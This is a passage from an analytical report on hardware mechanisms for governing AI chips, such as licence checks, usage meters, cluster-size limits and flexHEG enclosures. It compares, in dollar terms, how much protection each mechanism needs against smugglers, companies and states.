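| Licence check | Any penalty that works by withholding a licence | Location check, usage meter and cluster-size limit |
| Cluster-size limit | The total count for a model trained across pods, and the fallback rules for unlicensed chips | Each chip's own count and its location check |

### Class breaks and attacks repeated on each chip

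The damage from defeating a shared part also depends on whether an attacker has to defeat it again on every chip. Petrie and Aarne imagine a government that openly abandons a treaty and assigns thousands of experts to find flaws. A flaw in the software logic could let the government use one method across its whole fleet. A weakness in the hardware might still require work on each device, and the cost would depend on how long that work took and how often it succeeded.

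If every chip has its own device key, stealing one key affects only that chip, however many functions use the key. A secret that is the same on every chip creates a class break, meaning that one theft can compromise all of them. For example, an enclosure might respond to tampering by destroying the key that decrypts the chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to restore all its chips, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

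O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design of important parts, so that one attack would work on only a fraction of chips. They also expect new chip generations, perhaps every two years, to interrupt attackers' progress if manufacturers fix known flaws. Both measures help protect a fleet, but they are less useful against smugglers who can choose what to buy, because once an attack on one design became known, smugglers would look for chips of that design.

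Updates can also limit a class break. Each licence could specify the oldest firmware version it permits, so a chip with a known flaw in its meter would have to install the fix before its next licence worked. With three-month licences, the flaw would last about three months after the fix came out. But this doesn't work if the flaw lets the attacker ignore licences. The licence check and the firmware check need to be sound before the issuer can rely on updates to repair anything else.

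In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing systems, the security features meant to protect a cloud customer's data from whoever operates the machine. If the owner has had physical access, a valid signature from such a system therefore can't prove by itself that the signing key is still inside an untampered chip. Verifiers who rely on such keys also need other evidence, such as inspections, power readings or, if the method matures, GPU fingerprints.

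### A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, deliberately concentrate protection. A separate guarantee processor, which could carry out all four functions, sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can inspect and encrypt the data going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor, the accelerator and its memory. If sensors detect a breach, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

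Ansari argues that a single enclosure is easier to harden because the designer can concentrate all defensive resources on one boundary. Small security blocks spread across a chip, as in embedded off-switches, have much less room for defences.

Suppose a designer can afford protections that would cost an attacker $40,000 per chip to defeat. If the designer divides them equally among four functions, each function costs $10,000 to defeat, and an attacker who needs to defeat two pays $20,000. If one enclosure protects all four functions instead, the same attacker pays $40,000. As long as the costs simply add up, no division of the budget costs an attacker more than the single enclosure.

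A guarantee processor should also be easier to audit. It is smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. The same design could serve several makes of accelerator, while functions built into the accelerators would need a separate audit for each make.

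Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10. They estimate that the whole development programme, including software to check what the chips are doing, would cost $10 million to $100 million.

The processor would also use some of the computing capacity. By their rough calculation, encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power. Encrypting the traffic to its memory would take 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Ansari still considers it an open question how much passing everything through the processor would reduce performance.

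The main objection to the guarantee processor is that it is a "single point of failure", as Ansari puts it. Suppose the designer has overlooked a flaw that makes one protection almost free to defeat. If the functions are protected separately, an attacker who needs to defeat two of them still has to spend $10,000 on the one without the flaw. If the flaw is in the guarantee processor, the attacker can defeat all four functions for almost nothing. A single enclosure is therefore better against expensive physical attacks that the designer expects, while separate protection is safer against unnoticed flaws.

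It is also unclear how strong the enclosure would be. Petrie and Aarne know of four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. They still think governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Adapting such an enclosure to an accelerator may weaken it, because it would have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip.

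Larger enclosures are quicker to deploy but give an attacker more for each breach. If an enclosure costs $1 million to defeat, the attacker pays $1 million per chip when it holds one accelerator, but about $14,000 per chip when it holds a rack of 72. Repairs are also a problem, since a sealed rack needs enough spare chips inside to keep working after some fail.

If the guarantee processor is an add-on, someone could remove all four functions at once by diverting accelerators before it is fitted or by separating the two afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the components so that each works only with its partner. Building the processor into the accelerator would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take about four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier development.

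Designers can reduce the risk from a single flaw by using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. If each has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least two are flawed is 2.8%. But the vote doesn't help if all three follow the same faulty specification, or if an attacker who gets through their shared enclosure can tamper with them all.

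### Separate keys and checks

Alternatively, each function can have its own key and its own checks. An attacker who stole the location key could then report a false location but could not sign usage counts or admit a chip to a cluster.

Giving each function its own key protects valuable functions from weaknesses in less valuable ones. Location software has to respond to servers over the internet, and a designer might protect it lightly because a false location often gains an attacker little. If that software can use the same key as the meter, a flaw in it could allow an attacker to sign false usage counts. In the earlier examples, false locations gained a smuggling network about $17,000 per chip, while false usage records gained a government about $149,000. A shared key therefore needs enough protection against an attacker who could gain the larger sum, even if the chip mostly uses the key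 to report its location.

An easy partial solution is to include a purpose in every signed message and have protected hardware reject requests from the wrong function. The location software then couldn't obtain a signature on a usage count. This would not stop someone who had extracted the key.

Separate keys achieve little if one firmware check guards them all, because firmware that gets past the check could use every key. The designer would need to separate the code and the storage as well, and perhaps put the licence check in fixed circuits that firmware can't change. These measures take up more of the chip, give auditors more to examine, and create more chances for design mistakes.

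Some links between protections are useful. O'Gara and colleagues propose tamper defences that check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study each one in isolation. Any defence that detected a breach would then wipe the keys for every function. But a false alarm would also wipe them all. If each of four detectors wrongly reacted on 0.1% of chips a year, and any one of them could disable a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 400 a year, instead of 100 with one detector.

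A sensible compromise would be to put one strong enclosure around the chip and keep the keys and code for each function separate inside it. A physical attacker would still face the strong enclosure, and a software flaw in one function would be less likely to compromise the others.

Unless the designer also divided the authority to change the rules, a single update could still remove the licence rule, raise the cluster-size limit and alter the meter on every chip that accepted it. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign each update, with more signatures for larger changes. Each function could also have its own group of signatories, so that someone who stole enough keys to change the permitted locations couldn't use them to switch off licensing.

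## How do the four functions compare on the same chips, and how much protection does each need?

To compare the four functions, suppose one owner has 20,000 chips with all four on each chip. Each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, or about 40% of an H100's top speed. A cluster-size limit divides the chips into 40 pods of 500. In 90 days, one pod does about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and all 40 together do about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

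Suppose also that a law or treaty applies to training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single pod would need 19 months to reach that threshold, so a run covered by the rule needs several pods working together. The dollar values below are invented, and the calculations ignore any efficiency the pods lose when joined.

### What each defeat adds on its own

The result depends on whether the owner has valid licences.

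| Function defeated | Owner with valid licences | Owner whom the issuer has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | No computing, but hides where the chips are | No computing, but hides where the idle chips are |
| Usage meter | No computing, but hides how much work the chips did | Nothing, because there is no work to hide |
| Licence check | Nothing until the allowance runs out | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, but no single run above 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
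| Cluster-size limit | No extra FLOP, but one run of 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead of 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Nothing, because the chips don't run |

Defeating the licence check therefore gives the owner the most total computing, while defeating the cluster-size limit allows the largest training run. An owner who wants to serve customers or run agents cares about total computing and would gain nothing from joining the pods, but one who wants a better model than anyone else's cares mainly about the size of the largest run.

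### The number of devices

This comparison assumes that defeating a function gains the attacker $50 million, and it leaves out development costs and penalties for now. If the attacker has to compromise all 20,000 chips, the break-even cost is $2,500 per chip. If it only has to compromise 80 devices that link the pods, two for each pod, the break-even cost is $625,000 per device.

The $50 million gain is an assumption. If the gain were ten times larger, these figures would rise to $25,000 and $6.25 million, but each linking device would still need 250 times as much protection as each chip. Development costs and penalties don't change that ratio, but they make the figures more sensitive to the gain. If development costs and penalties total $30 million, raising the gain from $50 million to $500 million increases the break-even cost per chip from $1,000 to $23,500.

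The estimate of 80 devices is much less certain than the arithmetic based on it. If the attacker needed 20 devices per pod instead of two, the break-even cost for a $50 million gain would fall to $62,500 per device, which is still 25 times the figure for an attack on every chip.

The number of devices also affects how many people have to keep the secret. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to trust only a few employees with tampering, because any of them could report it, while a state could assign hundreds of specialists. If each device takes four hours, tampering with 20,000 chips would take 12 employees more than three years, but 300 specialists could finish in less than seven weeks. The same 12 employees could tamper with 80 devices in four working days. A company that couldn't secretly alter a whole data centre might therefore still be able to link its pods.

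### A smuggling broker, a company and a state

The **broker** sells diverted chips to buyers in an embargoed country, and the issuer has refused to license them. If buyers pay $10,000 more for a chip that works than for one that doesn't, defeating the licence check gains the broker $200 million. Faking locations gains nothing while the licence check still works, because nobody wants a chip that won't run. Once the check is defeated, faking locations hides the diversion and keeps the supply route open for another year, which is worth $60 million. The broker has no use for false usage records, and the cluster-size limit matters only if a buyer is planning a large training run.

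If the issuer renewed licences for any chip that reported a permitted location, the location check would need as much protection as the licence check.

The **company** has valid licences and permission to join all 40 pods, so the meter is the only function it has to defeat. It trains a model with 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wants to avoid the duties that apply above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would cost it $10 million. To get the recorded total under the threshold, it has to hide 84% of the computation, which means falsifying the records of about 16,800 chips.

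The **state** has signed a treaty and holds valid licences for ordinary work in separate pods. It wants to secretly train a model that would be worth $500 million to it. If each chip reports only its own operations, a run across joined pods leaves the same records as 40 permitted runs. The state therefore needs to defeat only the cluster-size limit.

If the same state instead left the treaty openly and lost its licences, it would have to defeat the licence check before it could use the chips at all. At the $20,000 per chip per year assumed in earlier examples, running the pods separately for 90 days is worth about $100 million. Joining them adds the other $400 million.

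| Attacker | Function to defeat | Gain | Devices | Break-even cost per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Licence check | $200 million | 20,000 | $10,000 |
| Broker, once the chips run | Location check | $60 million | 20,000 | $3,000 |
| Company | Usage meter | $10 million | 16,800 | $600 |
| State inside the treaty | Cluster-size limit | $500 million | 80 | $6.25 million |
| State outside the treaty | Licence check | $100 million | 20,000 | $5,000 |
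| State outside the treaty, once the chips run | Cluster-size limit | $400 million | 80 | $5 million |

For each function, at least one attacker gains nothing by defeating it, so no single ranking fits every attacker. The estimated gains could also be several times too high or too low. But the company's gain would have to be about 17 times larger before its meters needed as much protection as the broker's licence checks, and the cluster-size limit needs even more protection than those checks.

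The state outside the treaty has to pay for two attacks, so the designer can choose how to divide the cost between them. If the licence check costs $5,000 per chip to defeat, the state spends $100 million on it, and defeating each linking device must cost $5 million to deter the large run. If the licence check costs $25,000 per chip to defeat, that alone uses up the whole $500 million, and the linking devices need no protection. But the designer can't rely on the second arrangement, because the state inside the treaty already has licences and doesn't need to defeat the check.

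### What would change the ranking

The table below repeats the main break-even costs under four changes. Each change applies on its own.

| Change | Broker, licence check | Company, usage meter | State inside the treaty, cluster-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $600 | $6.25 million |
| Buyers can rent chips remotely | $1,500 | $600 | $6.25 million |
| Separate pods train 90% as well | $10,000 | $600 | $625,000 |
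| Officials find breaches within three weeks | $10,000 | Below zero | $312,500 |
| One device key serves every function | At least $6.25 million | At least $6.25 million | $6.25 million |

**Remote rental** mostly affects the broker. If renting gives buyers 85% of the value of owning a chip, they will pay the broker only $1,500 extra for one that works. Rental is much less useful to the state, which wants secrecy. Ansari points out that cloud providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. A state that rented 20,000 chips for 90 days would leave these records with a foreign company. It might rent through a front company, but the provider would still know that somebody had done a very large training run.

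**If training across separate pods improved**, the state could get 90% of the value without tampering, so defeating the limit would gain it only $50 million. The limit would no longer prevent the run, and the treaty would depend on detecting it. Detection is possible if the usage record follows the model from pod to pod, as in the flexHEG design. Hiding the run by falsifying individual chips' records would be worth $450 million, or about $26,800 for each of the 16,800 chips. The meter would therefore need far more protection against the state than against the company.

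The devices between the pods could remain the weakest point even then. If they pass along the usage record with the model updates, tampering with 80 of them might be enough to lose the record. The break-even cost would be $5.6 million per device, almost as much as before. A designer who expects training methods to improve therefore shouldn't assume that these devices will need less protection, even though they will be protecting a record instead of a speed limit.

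**Finding breaches within three weeks** interrupts the state's run when it is less than a quarter complete. If the unfinished model is worth $25 million, the break-even cost falls to $312,500 per device. The company gains nothing, because it has to carry out the duties anyway and pay a fine. The broker's gain from working chips doesn't change if the chips are in a country where officials can't seize them, but its gain from false locations falls from $3,000 per chip to about $170, because the route stays open for three extra weeks instead of a year.

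All of this assumes that someone can act on the discovery. If inspectors report a breach in week three and governments argue about it until week 13, the state will have its model before anyone acts.

If each chip uses one device key for every function, all the functions need the same protection. An attacker who extracts the keys of any 80 chips could use them to link the pods, so every chip's key needs $6.25 million of protection. That is far more than the broker or the company could justify spending. If manufacturers put the same key on every chip, the state would need to break only one, and would be willing to spend the full $500 million on it.

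Other uses of the chip can raise the requirement in the same way. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of a protected system. An enclosure that protects both the licence check and a model worth $500 million has to be strong enough to protect the model.

### When inspection is enough

Tamper evidence deters an attacker if the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. It works very well against the company, because an inspector who opened two of its chips at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one with false records, provided the tampering left physical traces. A penalty of about $10.3 million would then offset the gain.

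The state is a harder case because only 80 of its 20,000 chips show any traces of tampering. An inspector would have to open about 735 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one of the 80. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-evident measures as ones that let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but opening 735 sealed accelerators would be slow and expensive. Even with a 95% chance of detection, the penalty would have to cost the state more than $526 million to deter it.

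The designer can make this inspection much easier by moving the limit from the chips to 80 dedicated devices at the edges of the pods. Because the state would have to compromise all 80, the inspector would need to open only one.

An owner can also keep a few devices away from inspectors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company might report compromised ones as lost. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a run on 20,000 chips would have about 970 interruptions of all kinds in 90 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of Meta's unexpected interruptions. Eighty missing devices might therefore not look suspicious, but a company could not explain the loss of 16,800.

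Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to close this gap. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips would log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain those periods. Trusted parties would install tamper-resistant cameras over the clusters. They add that seals and cameras of the kind used to monitor nuclear material should be fairly easy to adapt. Some older seals can apparently be broken, but it would be difficult to break them on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed. Again, this would be less difficult with 80 devices than with thousands.

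All of these methods depend on a chip registry. Aarne and Petrie think a system could work without one only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations by themselves, and faced no threat from chips outside the system. They think this is very unlikely when governments first start relying on such devices.

So tamper evidence is enough if inspectors can reach the devices, arrive before the attacker has what it wants, and count on a penalty the attacker cares about. All three conditions hold for the company. They hold for the state only if inspections are frequent enough to interrupt a 90-day run or the penalty is large enough to outweigh a finished model. None of them holds for the broker's buyers.

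### When to pay for resistance

Inspectors cannot reach the broker's chips, so the licence check has to withstand the attack by itself. Petrie and Aarne similarly consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but want chips that must obey a rule in future to disable themselves before an attacker can get around the rule. Tamper evidence does not help with a smuggled chip because no inspector would see the broken seal, whereas a chip that destroys itself is worthless to the buyer.

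The break-even cost is only a minimum. O'Gara and colleagues report that some equipment for hardware attacks is getting cheaper and that techniques keep improving. If the cost of an attack fell by 20% a year, a licence check that cost $10,000 to defeat when the chip was new would cost about $4,100 to defeat after four years. The chip would also be worth less by then, but its value might fall more slowly than the cost of the attack, particularly if export controls kept newer chips out of the buyer's country. A designer who wants to allow for this needs a check that costs more than $10,000 to defeat when the chip is new. The thousands of separate security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* might achieve that, although nobody has built them.

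Designers also have to consider how much extra cost customers will accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in a data centre's total cost, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. If the chips cost $40,000 each, 5% of their price is $2,000 per chip, or $40 million for all 20,000. Spending $2,000 to make an attacker spend $10,000 seems achievable, but nobody could use that budget to make every chip cost $6.25 million to defeat.

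The same $40 million would pay for $500,000 of protection on each of 80 dedicated linking devices. This is another reason to enforce the cluster-size limit in those devices rather than in the chips, as long as the pods have seals too.

### When more hardening is wasted

Protection above the break-even cost achieves nothing, and a good workaround can bring that cost close to zero. While buyers can rent chips freely, raising the cost of defeating the licence check from $1,500 to $10,000 prevents no further attacks, because an attack already costs more than it gains. Officials would do more good by spending the money on checking who rents chips.

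Hardening the cluster-size limit becomes useless once developing an attack costs as much as the attacker would gain from defeating the limit. Suppose an attack on the linking devices costs $10 million to develop. If separate pods can produce a model worth 98% of what the joined cluster would produce, defeating the limit gains the state only $10 million. The attack would then not be profitable even if compromising each device cost nothing, so the designer could leave the speed limit almost unprotected. If the pods' model were worth only 90% as much, the state could afford to spend $500,000 compromising each device.

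If the duties apply only to models on the market, the company can also avoid them while keeping accurate records. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that it then sells. A rule that also covered unreleased models would help. Better meters wouldn't, because the scheme doesn't depend on inaccurate records.

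Designers would still be mistaken to base a chip's protection only on which workarounds are closed today. A government can restrict remote rental by changing its rules, while a chip keeps roughly the same physical protection for its whole life. If a designer expects rental to close during that time, the licence check needs protection worth $10,000 from the start. Improvements in distributed training, by contrast, are hard to reverse. A published workaround is unlikely to go away, so it is safer to give up hardening against the attack it replaces.

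### Two standards for resisting a state

Ansari and the designers of flexHEGs disagree about how secure a chip has to be against a government. Ansari would accept tamper-evident assurance, in which a state's cheating leaves evidence that inspectors can find by visiting sites, cutting open chips or spotting inconsistencies in a registry.

Petrie and colleagues aim for stronger protection, with enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states. They want chips to enforce rules where punishment doesn't work, either because the attacker is indifferent to it, like a terrorist group, or because the attacker is a state powerful enough to withstand it. They admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

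The two positions are closer than they look. Petrie and Aarne, writing in the same series, accept that a flexHEG need not withstand every attack, and is secure enough if most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Like CNAS (2024), they think the necessary defences depend on the setting. Both sides would rely heavily on inspection for a state that wants to stay in a treaty, but they differ over a state that no longer cares about being caught.

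Ansari's argument relies partly on the expense of attacking thousands of chips one by one. In the illustration, the argument is persuasive for the licence check and the meter. If each device cost $1 million to defeat, unlocking 20,000 chips would cost $20 billion, far more than the state could gain. The argument is not persuasive for the cluster-size limit, because compromising 80 devices would cost only $80 million, less than a sixth of what the run is worth. Deterrence for that limit therefore has to come mostly from tamper evidence.

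The flexHEG aim looks more achievable for licensing than for cluster limits. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if some do and others don't. By these definitions, an enclosure that cost $25,000 to defeat would be tamper-proof in this owner's licence check, at least for a single 90-day run, but only tamper-resistant around a linking device. Nobody knows what it would cost a state to defeat the best current enclosures, so we can't say whether either target is achievable.

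Petrie and colleagues also propose that devices stop working unless their owners install an update regularly, for example every three months. A 90-day run would just fit between two such updates. With monthly updates, the state could complete only a third of the run before it needed a new flaw to exploit. The treaty body could shorten the interval if it suspected cheating. A state that had physically disabled the update requirement could keep using its chips without updating them.

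Both standards have trouble with a state that compromises chips during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state may help design the devices used to verify it, and could introduce subtle weaknesses. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defence.

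As one layer of protection, Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If the test could detect the flaw, this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. It would almost certainly catch a batch of 20,000, but would have only an 8% chance of catching a batch of 80. They also propose assigning devices to customers at random. If a state hid 80 compromised devices in a production run of a million and then received 20,000 devices, it could expect to get only one or two of the compromised ones back. Random assignment would therefore protect the cluster-size limit much better than sampling, but only if the state can't interfere with the assignment.

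*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) questions whether the AI chips themselves can be secure enough for either standard. Because the same chips run the work and verify it, improving their security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid. The paper predicts that without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of insecure chips, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair, especially if the mechanisms are complex. For the owner in the illustration, replacing every chip would cost $800 million at $40,000 each. Replacing the 80 separate linking devices would cost a small fraction of that, so a treaty body could afford to replace them if their first design had flaws.
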